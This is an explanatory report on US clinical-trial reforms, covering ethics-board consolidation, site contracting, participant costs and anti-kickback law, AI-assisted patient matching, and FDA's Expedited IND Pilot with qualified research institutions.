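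NIH also plans a request for information on how to measure a trial's progress and success. Possible measures include whether a trial reaches its enrolment target, whether its results can be reproduced and whether they change medical practice. NIH wants to use these measures to identify struggling trials, help them finish and decide which ones to stop. A target based only on enrolment could reward investigators for planning small trials that are easy to fill, so NIH would need to consider statistical power as well.

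The third measure is an update of NIH's 1998 policy on monitoring data and safety. NIH wants better data and better protection for participants, with less paperwork. The update could improve how investigators run a trial, but it cannot make up for a design with too few participants.

Some trials have good reasons to be small, including first trials and trials for rare diseases. A trial can't enroll 500 participants if only 200 people are known to have the disease. NIH would do better to judge whether each trial is large enough to answer its question than to set one minimum size for all trials.

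### Fewer trials and stronger ones

FDA's and NIH's aims are compatible if sponsors put some of the money saved by skipping a second trial into a better first one. In the earlier example, a company could replace two trials of 500 people with one of 800 at the strict threshold. It would keep the same protection against a chance result with 20% fewer participants, and would open and close only one trial. But it would lose the second trial's independent check on bias, which confirmatory evidence would have to replace.

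A company would save far more by running one ordinary trial of 500 people, but a useless drug would then be 40 times as likely to pass by chance. Makary and Prasad assume savings closer to these when they promise that companies will avoid the whole cost of a second trial. FDA asks for a highly persuasive trial when the other evidence is limited, but it doesn't name a stricter threshold. Reviewers will therefore have to agree with each sponsor on how much of the saving to give up.

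NIH's measures will do little to strengthen the trials behind new drugs, because companies pay for most of those trials. Narayan and colleagues attribute only 0.3% of the registered studies of drugs approved in 2024 to NIH alone. For most new drugs, the strength of a single main trial will depend on what FDA demands before the trial starts. The agency wants sponsors to discuss their approach no later than the meeting at the end of Phase 2, while they can still change the trial's size and threshold.

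## Ethics review, site contracts and finding patients

After FDA's 30-day review period, a sponsor still needs an ethics board's approval and a signed contract with each hospital. HHS says these steps can add up to 13 months. The sponsor then has to find people who qualify for the trial, want to join and can afford to travel to it.

### Twenty boards for one trial

Suppose the bowel company's tablet has done well in early trials and the company now wants to test it at 20 hospitals. If the trial has no federal funding, each hospital can send the same protocol to its own ethics board, or IRB. The boards may meet at different intervals, such as weekly or monthly, and may ask for different changes, such as a clearer warning about liver damage in the consent form or an extra blood test.

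The hospitals can use slightly different consent forms, but they must all follow the same protocol. If one board insists on the blood test, the company must either change the board's mind or amend the protocol and send it back to the other 19. Even if each board had only a 10% chance of asking for such a change, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 did.

Hospitals that share a single IRB sign a reliance agreement, which sets out which duties belong to the board and which to the hospitals. The board still has to learn about local matters such as state law, and each hospital can decline to take part. NIH supports a national platform called SMART IRB, which offers a ready-made reliance agreement, and plans to expand its use.

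HHS also blames delays on review boards that wait for an IND to go into effect before they look at the protocol. Using a single IRB would not fix that, so the department wants to try earlier review in its pilot with outside experts. Earlier review would help a first trial more than a single IRB would, because a first trial often runs at one clinic and has only one board anyway.

### Whether a single board saves time

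Most federally funded research conducted at more than one American site must already use a single institutional review board (IRB). NIH has required this since 2018 for the research it funds. The Common Rule, an ethics policy that most federal research agencies follow, has required it since 2020. Neither requirement usually applies to a trial that a company funds itself.

HHS cites no study of whether these requirements made reviews faster, but there is some older evidence from cancer trials. *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (Wagner and colleagues, 2010) compared hospitals that used the institute's central board with hospitals that relied on their own. Reviews with the central board took about 34 fewer days and about six fewer hours of staff time, but the board cost more to run than the hospitals saved. Hospitals chose whether to use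 it, so some of the difference may be because better-organised hospitals were more likely to sign up.

Saving a month is useful, but it is a small part of 13 months. A single IRB can also add work at first, because hospitals have to negotiate reliance agreements and change their procedures.

### FDA's unfinished rule

Congress told FDA in 2016 to bring its rules on research participants into line with the Common Rule. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed that all American institutions in an FDA-regulated multi-site trial rely on one IRB. *Institutional Review Boards*, the page for FDA's economic analysis, adds that the requirement would cover only the American part of a trial and would have some exceptions.

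Commenters wanted more flexibility and a closer match with the Common Rule, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders seek flexibility, greater harmonization*. FDA then expected to publish the final rule in January 2026, as WCG's *Demystifying FDA Processes* reported. That date passed, and FDA does not appear to have finished the rule by early December. HHS plans to propose a separate rule on research exemptions and IRB oversight, which APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) lists for public universities.

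Formal rulemaking can take more than a year, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026). *Inching Toward Harmonization* (2024), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes another rule from the same effort, which lets IRBs waive informed consent in some minimal-risk studies. FDA proposed that rule in November 2018 and took about five years to finish it. At that pace, the single IRB rule would be finished in late 2027.

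University hospitals may not like the result. WCG expects the sponsor to choose the board, leaving each hospital to accept the choice or stay out of the trial. WCG, which sells ethics reviews to sponsors, would probably gain business. A sponsor that chooses and pays the only board could also favour one with a reputation for easy approvals. At present, a strict board at one hospital can expose a danger that the other 19 boards missed.

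HHS answers that repeated reviews of the same document add work without a corresponding benefit to participants. That is probably true of most repeat reviews, but HHS offers no data on how often a second board finds a serious problem. FDA could reduce the risk by more frequently inspecting the boards that review many large trials. It would also need to settle the practical questions that Ropes & Gray raises, including who checks state law and which institution keeps the records.

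### Budgets and contracts

The company and each hospital negotiate a budget that lists what each participant's visits will cost, including scans, blood tests, nurses' time and the hospital's overheads. Someone also has to separate the procedures the company pays for from those the patient's insurer would have covered anyway. The contract covers matters such as who pays if the drug injures someone, who owns the data and whether the doctors may publish a disappointing result.

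HHS reports that negotiating the budget alone can take from a couple of weeks to several months. The causes it lists include poor communication, mismatched priorities and protocol amendments during the negotiation. If the company adds a scan in week six, for example, the hospital has to price it and may want to reopen a nearly settled budget.

Many hospitals use the National Cancer Institute's target of 90 days to activate a trial, or get it ready to enrol patients. HHS says that "some data" show activation taking well over 160 days. It does not give an average or say how many hospitals meet the target, so it is unclear how common long delays are.

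A master agreement can save some of this time. The company and a hospital negotiate the legal terms once, and for each later trial they add only a budget and a description of the work. A large drug company that runs ten trials at the same hospital would avoid nine legal negotiations. The fifteen-person bowel company has only one drug, so it would gain nothing from a master agreement of its own, but it would benefit from a standard contract that many hospitals accept without changes.

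HHS can encourage such contracts, but TrialBlazer gives it no new power to make a private hospital sign one, accept a price or finish by a deadline. HHS has more influence over hospitals that want its money. The National Cancer Institute is already working with cancer centres to open trials faster, and NIH plans to request information on how to measure start-up times. NIH could then consider a hospital's record when it awards grants, though it has not said it will.

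Otherwise, HHS promises public roundtables on hospital contracting and will use its pilot to look for ways to speed up contracting. ARPA-H has a separate project on new trial sites. These are modest commitments given that the department calls the steps after an IND "a rate-limiting step" in starting American trials.

### Why willing patients don't enrol

HHS cites a 2024 study in which fewer than 5% of cancer patients received treatment in a trial, although more than 70% were willing to take part. This gap overstates how many more patients would enroll if invited, because saying yes in a survey requires no commitment, and many patients have no suitable trial nearby or do not meet the entry criteria.

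Some patients never hear about a trial because their doctor does not mention it. HHS says doctors often lack the time to search for trials, check complicated criteria and explain the options, and are not properly paid for that work. Doctors outside large research hospitals may also know little about which trials are recruiting.

Patients who do hear about a trial may find it too expensive. The sponsor usually provides the experimental drug free, but patients may still owe a co-payment for routine care during the trial. Payments for their time can also bring an unexpected tax bill or make them ineligible for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. If a state's limit is $1,800 a month and a participant earns $1,700, a $200 stipend that counts as income puts them over it.

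Distance adds to the cost. In a letter to the Inspector General that 128 other organisations joined, ACS CAN (2026), the advocacy arm of the American Cancer Society, cited evidence that nearly 38% of Americans over 35 would have to drive more than 50 miles to reach a trial site funded by the National Cancer Institute. Almost 17% would have to travel at least 100 miles. In one study, patients with low incomes travelled an average of 238 miles to a trial, compared with 49 miles for those with middle incomes.

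ACS CAN also counted the cancer trials near each state capital in June 2026. It found 1,811 within 100 miles of Hartford, Connecticut, but only 85 within 100 miles of Charleston, West Virginia, although West Virginia has the country's second-highest rate of cancer. The method is rough because some capitals are small towns far from the state's main hospitals, but that probably doesn't account for such a large gap.

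### One patient's costs

A 67-year-old woman with ulcerative colitis joins the bowel company's trial. She has Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and lives 120 miles from the hospital. She visits twice a month and stays one night each time because the appointments start early. The table's prices are assumptions. Its last column shows whether the HHS Inspector General has issued advisory opinions on sponsors covering each cost for trial participants.

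| Cost | Amount per month | Inspector General's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Driving 480 miles at 30 cents a mile | $144 | None |
| Two hotel nights | $260 | None |
| Meals and parking | $100 | None |
| Two lost shifts at work | $240 | None |
| Her 20% share of $600 of routine care | $120 | Ten favourable opinions, each for specified trials |
| Total | $864 | |

Over six months she would spend or lose $5,184. Her monthly total is not unusual. In a 2024 study that ACS CAN cites, 29% of trial participants needed $501 to $1,000 a month for trial-related expenses, and another 34% needed more.

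Her co-payment is the second-smallest cost, but it is the only one for which the Inspector General has told sponsors whether they can pay. The other costs would be for ordinary things such as petrol and a hotel room, and the sponsor's lawyers would have to judge for themselves whether it could safely cover them.

### How fraud law applies to helping her

The anti-kickback statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully pay someone, or offer to pay them, to bring in business that a federal health programme pays for. A conviction can mean ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. While the woman is in the trial, the hospital bills Medicare for her routine care. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the sponsor's money induced her to use services at Medicare's expense.

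A second law bans gifts that are likely to influence which provider a Medicare or Medicaid patient chooses. The penalties are civil, but the government has less to prove, because it is enough that the giver should have known the gift's likely effect. A free hotel room near a particular hospital could count as such a gift.

A company could use a trial as cover for a kickback, though Congress did not write these laws with trials in mind. It might run a "study" of a drug already on sale, pay patients to join, and then keep them on the drug while Medicare pays for it. The danger is smaller with an unapproved tablet, because the company cannot yet sell it. It is smaller still in a first trial in healthy volunteers, who may need no care that Medicare would cover. Ropes & Gray cites a study in which the median payment in such trials was $3,070.

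A sponsor can ask the Inspector General for an advisory opinion on its own plan. In March 2026, the maker of an implanted device for heart failure got permission to cover trial participants' share of their Medicare costs. The Inspector General found that the payments would technically break both laws but carried little risk of fraud, according to Katten's *OIG Greenlights Cost Sharing Subsidies for Medicare Enrollees* (2026). An opinion protects only the company that asked for it, so other companies have to request their own.

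It is less clear how many payments these laws prevent. An HHS review of 7,648 American studies found that about 60% offered participants some compensation, according to Ropes & Gray, so most sponsors find a way to pay something. The laws may still make them pay less, or leave out people on Medicare and Medicaid, but the review does not show how often.

### The Inspector General's fourteen questions

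In June, the HHS Office of Inspector General asked in *Medicare and State Health Care Programs* (2026) whether trials need a new safe harbor, or exception, under the anti-kickback statute. Payments that met the safe harbor's conditions would also be exempt from the ban on gifts to patients. An exception to the gift ban alone would still leave sponsors open to prosecution under the anti-kickback statute.

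Most of the 14 questions concern what those conditions should be. The Inspector General asked about caps on payments, proof of financial need, and whether only sponsors should be allowed to pay. It also asked whether to protect payments only in government-sponsored trials. ACS CAN objected that this limit would exclude most patients, because companies sponsor almost ten times as many cancer trials as NIH does.

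The group wants sponsors to set out the payments in the protocol, get IRB approval in advance, keep records and never pass the cost to federal programmes. Support could not depend on the patient using the company's other products. Under these terms, the bowel company could pay for the woman's travel, hotel and meals, and perhaps give her a modest stipend for her time.

Supporters have changed their minds about how much a safe harbor should cover. The proposal from ACS CAN (2025) covered travel, lodging, childcare and lost wages but not medical bills, and applied only to cancer and other life-threatening diseases. A colitis patient would probably have received nothing under it. The group's 2026 letter sets no such limit and lists co-payments among the burdens that support could relieve. MRCT Center (2026), a research centre that works on the ethics and conduct of trials, also wants to protect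 both repayment of costs and compensation.

The National Health Council (2026), which represents nearly 200 organisations, also welcomed the questions. It signed ACS CAN's letter as well, so the two responses are not independent signs of support.

By late September the Inspector General had not decided which payments to protect. Hobbs (2026) wrote in *Watchdog Wednesday* on 23 September that the United States was "poised to allow payments to clinical trial participants" but that their exact form remained undecided. Many participants already receive payments, so a safe harbor would mainly clarify the legal position. ACS CAN expects many sponsors to stay cautious if the Inspector General issues only a bulletin.

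### When payment becomes pressure

Ethics boards have a different worry, that a large payment might persuade someone to ignore a serious risk or hide an illness that would keep them out of the trial. Ethicists call this undue inducement. It can harm the participant, and a hidden illness can also distort the results.

The danger depends on what the money is for. If the company repays the woman's hotel bill, she is no better off than if she had stayed at home, so the money gives her no reason to accept more risk. In its guidance, FDA says that reimbursing reasonable travel and lodging costs raises no concern about undue influence. A $3,000 bonus for finishing the trial is riskier, because she might keep taking the tablet despite side effects. Smaller payments after each visit would avoid this.

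ACS CAN writes that attempts to find undue influence have found no link to payment, and that low pay can itself harm participants. It also says IRBs tend to be stricter about payment than federal officials want. ACS CAN is an advocacy group, and people who join a trial for the money may not admit it to researchers. But its argument is strong for travel costs, because refusing to cover them mainly keeps out people who cannot afford the trip.

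The Inspector General asked whether an IRB's review of payments could also guard against fraud. An IRB can judge whether $500 might impair someone's judgement, but it may be unable to tell whether a company is steering patients towards products that Medicare will later pay for. The record-keeping that ACS CAN proposes would be more useful for detecting this.

### Trials in the medical record

Paying the woman's costs helps only if someone tells her about the trial. HHS wants to use electronic health records to make this easier. ONC, which certifies the records software, could require it to connect to ClinicalTrials.gov, the federal trial registry. A doctor who opened her record would then see which colitis trials were recruiting and where.

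The link would reach doctors outside hospitals too, since about 90% of providers use certified software. But ONC has said only that it "could propose" the link in a future regulation. The requirement would apply first to software companies, and a doctor with ten minutes per patient could still ignore the list, as doctors ignore other alerts.

The registry would also give only a rough match. It lists a trial's disease, location and recruitment status in searchable fields, but usually gives the detailed entry criteria in ordinary prose. A colitis trial might exclude people who have taken an antibody drug in the past 12 weeks or whose liver tests are more than twice the normal limit. The doctor would still have to check each criterion by hand.

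HHS therefore also wants machine-readable protocols. The antibody criterion would become a list of drug codes and a date range, and the liver criterion would become a named test with a numerical limit. Software could then compare both with the patient's record. Sponsors could reuse the same instructions in other systems, and regulators could check parts of a submission automatically. Three standards organisations are already developing common formats. HHS sees an "opportunity" to speed up this work with substantial investment but does not say how much.

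Some criteria cannot be written precisely as code. For example, a protocol may exclude anyone the investigator thinks is unlikely to attend every visit. Records can also be wrong or incomplete, especially when a patient has used several hospitals.

Ropes & Gray points out that HHS has not explained how health privacy law would apply. Searching patients' records and contacting those who match usually involves protected information. It is also unclear whether the software company, the hospital or the sponsor would be responsible if something went wrong. The plan does not mention HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which could clarify the privacy rules.

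### How well AI matches patients

Large language models can read entry criteria and doctors' notes written in ordinary prose, so hospitals can use them without waiting for every protocol to become machine-readable. NIH researchers tested one such system, TrialGPT, in *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Jin and colleagues, 2024). It correctly judged whether patients met individual criteria in about 87% of 1,015 cases, compared with 89% to 90% for medical experts. In a separate test, it cut the time doctors spent screening patients by about 43%.

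With an accuracy of 87% per criterion, the software would still make at least one error for most patients when a trial has many criteria. If a trial has 20 and the errors are independent, the software would get every one right for only about 7 patients in 100, compared with about 9 to 12 for the experts. Many of the errors would not change the final decision, because a patient who fails three criteria is ineligible even if the software detects only two. Still, someone should check the software's answers before a patient makes a long trip to a trial site.

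The best evidence on enrolment comes from a randomised trial, *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models* (Unlu and colleagues, 2025). Staff looked for participants for a heart failure study among 4,476 patients, using an AI tool for about half of them. They identified 20.4% of the patients in the AI group as eligible, compared with 12.7% in the other group, and enrolled 35 patients from the AI group and 19 from the other.

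That is nearly twice as many participants from the same number of patients. But fewer than 2% of the AI group joined the study, so most of the recruiting work remained. The results also come from one health system, where the records were probably better organised than in many small hospitals. Both studies used versions of GPT-4, and today's models are much more capable, so they are probably more accurate.

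### Trials closer to home

Better matching will not help a patient in Charleston if the nearest suitable trial is in another state. NIH plans to support decentralised trials, in which participants do most things at home or a local clinic, and hybrid trials, which still require some visits to the main hospital. It particularly wants to reach rural and tribal communities by building on CARE for Health, a programme that brings research into primary care.

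In a hybrid version of the bowel trial, the company could post the tablets to the woman's home. She would speak to the investigator by video and give blood at a clinic in her town. If this replaced one of her two monthly trips, her costs would fall from $864 to $492, assuming her share of routine care stayed the same. The company would have to train the local staff and make sure that different laboratories gave comparable results.

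Schell quotes Anthony Corso of Veeva Systems as saying that decentralised trials work only with modern, standardised technology that lets data move easily. Veeva sells trial software, so Corso has an interest in this claim, but a hospital does need to receive a worrying blood result quickly. Rural patients with poor internet connections may also struggle with video visits and monitoring devices.

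NIH says it will "explore" these approaches and look for ways to link them with federal spending on rural health. It gives no budget, deadline or target for the number of rural participants. FDA plans more guidance on building randomised trials into ordinary care, so that patients can join through the doctors they already see. NIH also intends to write a policy on giving participants the results of their research, and hopes this will encourage more people to take part.

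Remote trials suit later testing of a drug whose main side effects doctors already know. In a first trial, staff need to watch volunteers closely after each new dose and treat a bad reaction at once, so most visits have to be at the clinic.

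## The Expedited IND Pilot, June to December 2026

In the Expedited IND Pilot, FDA is testing a new way to prepare first-in-human trials. A company works with a qualified research institution (QRI), an outside body of experts, and shows FDA the parts of its IND as it prepares them instead of waiting until the whole file is ready. Ethics review and hospital contracts proceed at the same time. The pilot is voluntary, and other sponsors can still file INDs the usual way.

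### From proposal to launch

The plan first appeared in FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), published on 24 June with about 30 questions for the public. FDA later extended the comment deadline from 22 July to 24 August. Meanwhile, Karim Mikhail, who heads FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, argued for the pilot in an essay, *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*. FDA officials explained their thinking further in a webinar on 6 August, which Wicks (2026) summarised in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, a post on a blog about FDA law.

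On 15 September, 22 days after comments closed, FDA (2026) announced the final design and began taking applications, which were due by 30 October. FDA aims to settle the list of participants by 18 December, according to Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*.

FDA had not named any participants by early December. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, told a cancer research meeting in November that there was significant public interest in the pilot, as reported in RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. FDA has not published a count of suitable applications.

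The first INDs should arrive in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026). But at the webinar, FDA told companies to join early in their preparations so that the pilot could speed them up. If a company joins on 18 December, at the point where sponsors usually request a pre-IND meeting, and then takes the average 380 days, it would file on 2 January 2028. Many of the INDs filed in 2027 will therefore come from companies that were already well advanced when they joined, and these INDs will be the least useful for judging whether the pilot saves time.

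### Who can be a QRI

A QRI can be a university medical centre, a hospital network, a CRO, a firm of regulatory advisers or another research organisation. In June, FDA proposed that each should have a record of successful applications and experts in all three parts of an IND. It should also have access to an ethics board and a Phase 1 clinic, either its own or a partner's. At the webinar, officials added expertise in clinical pharmacology, the study of how a drug and the human body act on each other, and said a QRI might need further expertise for particular drugs.

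FDA has no list of approved QRIs. The company finds an institution it considers qualified, and the two apply together. This is why the pilot's main page, by FDA (2026), refers to "prospective" QRIs. FDA may certify QRIs after the pilot. Nguyen expects the agency to base the certification criteria partly on the INDs that pilot companies file, so an IND with serious gaps would count against the QRI that advised on it.

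Only companies that intend to sell their drug can take part. FDA wants a mix of diseases, drug types, company sizes and kinds of QRI. It has mentioned an interest in rare diseases, cancer, and cell and gene therapies. It also considers when a company plans to file its IND.

### What the QRI does

Suppose the fifteen-person company with the bowel tablet applies with a university medical centre. Under the June proposal, the centre first checks for conflicts of interest and signs an agreement with the company. It then meets the company regularly, brings in specialists when needed and gives written advice on each part of the IND.

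A toxicologist at the centre might notice slight liver damage in rats at the highest dose and recommend a lower starting dose and weekly blood tests for the volunteers. A manufacturing expert might point out that the company is planning a validation study that FDA does not expect before a first trial. The company can reject either expert's advice, because it remains responsible for the IND.

However, the QRI must keep records of its recommendations and its dealings with the company, and share them with FDA through a new online platform. If the company rejects the lower dose, FDA's reviewers can ask why. This protects participants, but it could also make the company and the QRI less frank with each other. A small company may hesitate to tell the QRI about a puzzling result if FDA will see the QRI's notes, and the QRI may write more cautiously for the same reason.

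FDA said in June that it expected companies to pay QRIs directly after the pilot ended, and that it would not set or collect the fees. It did not say who would pay during the pilot, so that depends on each company's agreement with its QRI. The fees would be an extra cost for companies, because FDA does not charge to review an IND. But many companies already pay consultants or a CRO for similar help, and QRI fees could replace some of that spending.

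### What FDA sees, and when

Mikhail describes a natural order for the three parts. The animal and laboratory results usually come first because they show whether the drug is safe enough to give to people. Manufacturing data follow as the company learns more about its product. The trial plan comes last because its dose and safety checks depend on the other two parts. FDA gives feedback on each part as it arrives.

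FDA calls this a rolling submission, but according to Wicks, officials explained at the webinar that companies would discuss each part with FDA as it developed rather than formally file the IND in electronic instalments. The bowel company might first send its plan for the animal studies, revise it after FDA's comments, and return with the results. Nguyen writes that companies can attach questions to each part and ask for a meeting about it.

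In the ordinary process, a company usually gets one pre-IND meeting to cover everything. If it meets early, it has little manufacturing data to discuss. If it waits, it may learn too late that FDA wanted a different animal study. Several shorter exchanges would avoid this problem if FDA answers promptly. Wicks noted in August that FDA had not explained how quickly it would review each part.

The legal 30-day review period stays the same and starts when the company submits the last part. FDA hopes its reviewers will find few surprises then, because they will already have seen most of the material.

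The pilot's success depends largely on whether FDA sticks to its earlier comments. Pre-IND advice does not bind the agency, but officials said at the webinar that they intended to "stay true" to what they told companies during the pilot. Reviewers would still have to reconsider if new evidence emerged, for example if FDA accepted a plan for a rat study in February and the rats had seizures in June. Changing their minds without new evidence would be harder to defend, and companies would soon stop relying on the early feedback.

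### One drug on two timelines

The table shows the bowel tablet's timeline on both routes. It assumes that the company takes the average 380 days to prepare its IND on either route, and that ethics approval and the contract with one clinic together take six months. On the ordinary route, the company and the clinic wait for FDA's go-ahead before starting on the ethics approval and the contract.

| Step | Ordinary route | Pilot |
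|---|---|---|
| Preparation begins | 1 January 2027: company requests a pre-IND meeting | 1 January 2027: company starts work with its QRI |
| FDA comments on animal studies | By 2 March, at one meeting about everything | February, on the plan; July, on the results |
| FDA comments on manufacturing | At the same meeting | September |
| Draft trial plan ready | 1 October; company keeps it until filing | 1 October; company sends it to FDA, the ethics board and the clinic |
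| Company files the complete IND | 16 January 2028 | 16 January 2028 |
| FDA's 30 days end | 15 February | 15 February |
| Ethics approval and contract complete | 15 August | 1 April |
| First participant | Mid-August 2028 | Early April 2028 |

The pilot saves four and a half months in this example, entirely by starting the ethics review and contract talks earlier. A faster FDA review would not save more time, because even if the agency gave its go-ahead after 10 days instead of 30, the company would still have to wait until 1 April for its contract. Filing two months sooner would not help either, unless the draft trial plan was also ready sooner.

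If ethics approval and the clinic's contract take only two months, the ordinary company can start on 15 April and the pilot company on 15 February. The saving falls to two months, and FDA's review becomes the last step, so a quicker review would bring the trial forward.

Early feedback could also prevent a clinical hold. If FDA stopped the trial on 15 February over a missing test that takes two months, the hold could last until mid-May, including 30 days for FDA to consider the company's response. In the pilot, FDA might notice the missing test in July 2027, and the company could do it before filing. But this helps only companies that would otherwise have faced a hold.

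FDA officials conceded at the webinar that some of the biggest time savings may come from the steps after the IND, since a 30-day review leaves limited time to cut. This raises the question of how much the pilot itself adds, because a company doesn't need a QRI to start those steps early. The rules don't require an ethics board to wait for FDA before reviewing a protocol, so a company outside the pilot could also send its draft to the board on 1 October, if the board were willing to read it.

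Many companies wait because starting early can waste money. If FDA later asks for a lower dose, the ethics board has to review the protocol again, and the clinic may have to revise its budget. If the last animal study goes badly, the company will have paid lawyers to negotiate a contract for a trial that never happens. FDA's early comments reduce these risks, which may be the pilot's most useful contribution to the steps after an IND.

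FDA and its supporters also use "two years" to refer to different periods. Mikhail writes that Phase 1 trials may take up to two years to complete in the United States and nine months in China. Nguyen uses "two years" for the time from the pre-IND meeting to the start of the trial. HHS's figures for preparation, FDA review and site start-up add up to about 26 months at most, which fits Nguyen's usage better. The difference matters because the pilot can get trials started sooner but cannot shorten the trials themselves.

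Kennedy's estimate that the pilot could save 6 to 12 months is also a goal. Pharmaceutical Executive advised its readers in June to treat it as a policy objective until FDA had shown results.

### What changed between June and September

| Feature | June proposal | Design by the autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Institutions ask to join a network of QRIs | A company applies with a QRI it has chosen |
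| What FDA reviews early | Completed parts of the IND and the QRI's recommendations | Parts of the IND as they develop, with questions and meetings |
| Ethics review | QRI supports it in parallel | Companies expected to obtain it before FDA clears the IND |
| Conflicts of interest | QRI screens for them; FDA asks what else is needed | FDA sets requirements for participants |
| FDA's powers | Unchanged | Unchanged |
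| The 30-day review | Starts with the last part | Starts with the last part |
| Measures of success | FDA asks for suggestions | Four intended outcomes, with measures to follow |

The most important change is in who applies. FDA can now assess whether a particular QRI suits a particular drug, instead of having to judge institutions in general. A centre with excellent cancer specialists might be a poor adviser on a gene therapy for the eye. However, the company chooses its own adviser and may prefer one that is easy to please.

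After the comments, FDA kept the basic plan, including the QRIs, the early feedback and the link with ethics review and contracts, although several commenters wanted it to drop or postpone parts of this.

### Whether the delay is FDA's

The strongest opposition came from the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that studies the safety and effectiveness of medical products. In *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), it opposed the pilot as proposed, partly because FDA had not shown that its own review was what slowed companies down. It accepted that working with a QRI could help academic researchers and companies spot scientific problems earlier, and it suggested improvements.

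The objection is sound for the 30-day review, and FDA officials have largely agreed with it. FDA's main argument, which HHS also made in the roadmap, is that companies unsure of the requirements "routinely over-submit data", as Mikhail puts it. If he is right, FDA can cause months of delay before a reviewer opens the file. But he gives no figures for how much unnecessary data companies submit or how long they take to produce it.

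Better advice would also do little to reduce delays from other causes, such as long animal studies or a lack of money. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Comments on Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) supported the pilot as "a valuable step", but only as part of a larger effort.

### Who the QRI works for

FDA wants the QRI to be the company's partner and also to give objective advice that the agency can use. These roles can conflict, because a QRI that depends on fees from companies has a reason to please them, and one that often recommends extra studies may lose customers to a less strict competitor.

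The conflict grows if the QRI has other business in the trial. The university centre in the example might help to write the protocol, run the ethics board that reviews it and own the clinic that the company pays to run the trial. If the board rejects the trial, the centre loses that payment. Federal rules keep board members with a conflict of interest out of the review, but they do not stop an institution from running a board while its other departments earn money from the same sponsor.

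A guest columnist in Clinical Leader wrote that FDA had left "a significant governance gap" by asking industry to design the safeguards while declining to regulate the fees. The columnist also warned that a QRI that combines advice, ethics review and trial sites could be exposed to prosecution under the anti-kickback law. That risk is probably greater for a first cancer trial, in which a hospital bills Medicare for the patients' routine treatment, than for a first trial in healthy volunteers.

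Harvard's MRCT Center supported the goal of faster first trials but cautioned that the pilot could add complexity, cost and conflicts of interest. Its *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026) called for clear roles and standards, stronger safeguards for independence and more flexibility in choosing QRIs.

FDA's main reply is that QRIs only advise. The agency alone decides whether a trial may start, and it can still impose a hold, inspect a site, or disqualify an investigator or an ethics board. It also requires participants to deal with conflicts of interest, and the records QRIs share should make one-sided advice easier to spot.

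Companies already pay for much of the advice they receive, and many use commercial ethics boards, so the pilot did not create these conflicts. It could make them more dangerous if FDA's reviewers looked less closely at a file because a respected university had checked it. FDA says this will not happen. But it cited the limits on reviewers' time as a reason for the pilot, and it hopes good advice from QRIs will let reviewers concentrate on the issues that need them. FDA can save much of its reviewers' time only by relying to some extent on the QRIs' work.

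Arnold & Porter also expected questions about FDA's legal basis for such reliance, although the firm noted that the agency would keep full control over INDs. These questions would become more pressing if FDA certified QRIs after the pilot and gave their clients faster reviews.

### Whether outside experts add anything

The trade group BIO asked whether QRIs would have the same level of expertise as FDA's reviewers. It warned that without that expertise, the extra review could "add unnecessary complexity and potential inconsistency", according to RAPS's *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA’s expedited IND pilot*.

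FDA's reviewers see confidential files from many competing companies, so they may know that a similar molecule damaged the kidneys in another company's dogs. A university cannot easily match this knowledge, because a QRI knows the published research and its own clients' drugs but not other companies' confidential files. But a professor who has spent thirty years on bowel disease may understand the patients better than a reviewer who handles many diseases.

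Conflicting advice from a QRI and FDA would seriously hurt a small company. Suppose the QRI says that one month of rat data is enough, but FDA says in July that it wants three. The company would have paid for advice it cannot use and lost several months, so it would have done better to ask FDA first. FDA will comment on the study plan before the company starts the study, which should reveal such disagreements early. In June, the agency asked the public how, and how quickly, it should resolve disagreements with QRIs.

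The drug industry group PhRMA wanted to know how the pilot would fit with pre-IND meetings, which companies often rely on for FDA's views. If early feedback replaces the meeting, companies may lose a discussion with all of FDA's specialists at once. If companies get both, FDA has to provide more advice with the same reviewers. By autumn, FDA had made clear that companies in the pilot could request meetings on individual parts, so participants should get more contact with the agency than other sponsors.

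PhRMA's question also suggests a simpler reform, in which FDA could offer every company two or three short meetings instead of one, without involving a QRI. Companies can already hire experts but cannot buy extra time with an FDA reviewer, so if the pilot works, the additional FDA feedback may well be the reason.

### How much a QRI should do

BIO also wanted QRIs to concentrate on the IND and leave ethics review and trial sites to others, because these require different skills. A narrower role would reduce the conflicts of interest as well. But Mikhail thinks the model shows its "full value" when QRIs handle all three, and the timelines above support his view of where most of the time is spent.

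MassBio (2026), which represents biotechnology companies in Massachusetts, took a middle position, arguing that FDA should not require QRIs to own an ethics board or a clinic because this would exclude small, specialised institutions with expertise. FDA had already proposed to accept partnerships, and by the autumn it spoke of coordinating these activities "where appropriate."

A partnership would preserve some independence, since the ethics board would not belong to the company's adviser. It might be slower than a single institution whose toxicologist, lawyer and clinic manager can meet in one room. FDA could compare QRIs that own their clinics with ones that rely on partners, if it had enough of each.

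### Small companies and a quick launch

The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents makers of cell and gene therapies, worried that the pilot would favour larger sponsors. FDA had raised the same concern in its June questions. The timetable added to the problem, because companies had 45 days from the launch to find a QRI, agree on terms and apply. A large company could turn to a university or CRO it already worked with, while a company of fifteen people might have had no such partner.

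Arnold & Porter predicted that companies might race to sign up the best centres. That matters little in a small pilot, but if FDA later makes the model permanent, a few well-known QRIs could have waiting lists and high prices, making advice hardest to get for the companies that need it most.

ACRO had more to gain from the pilot than most, because the CROs it represents could become QRIs, but it found the proposal too vague. It asked for clearer objectives and at least one workshop with industry before the launch, since basic terms such as "QRI" and "rolling review" needed more discussion than a written comment allowed.

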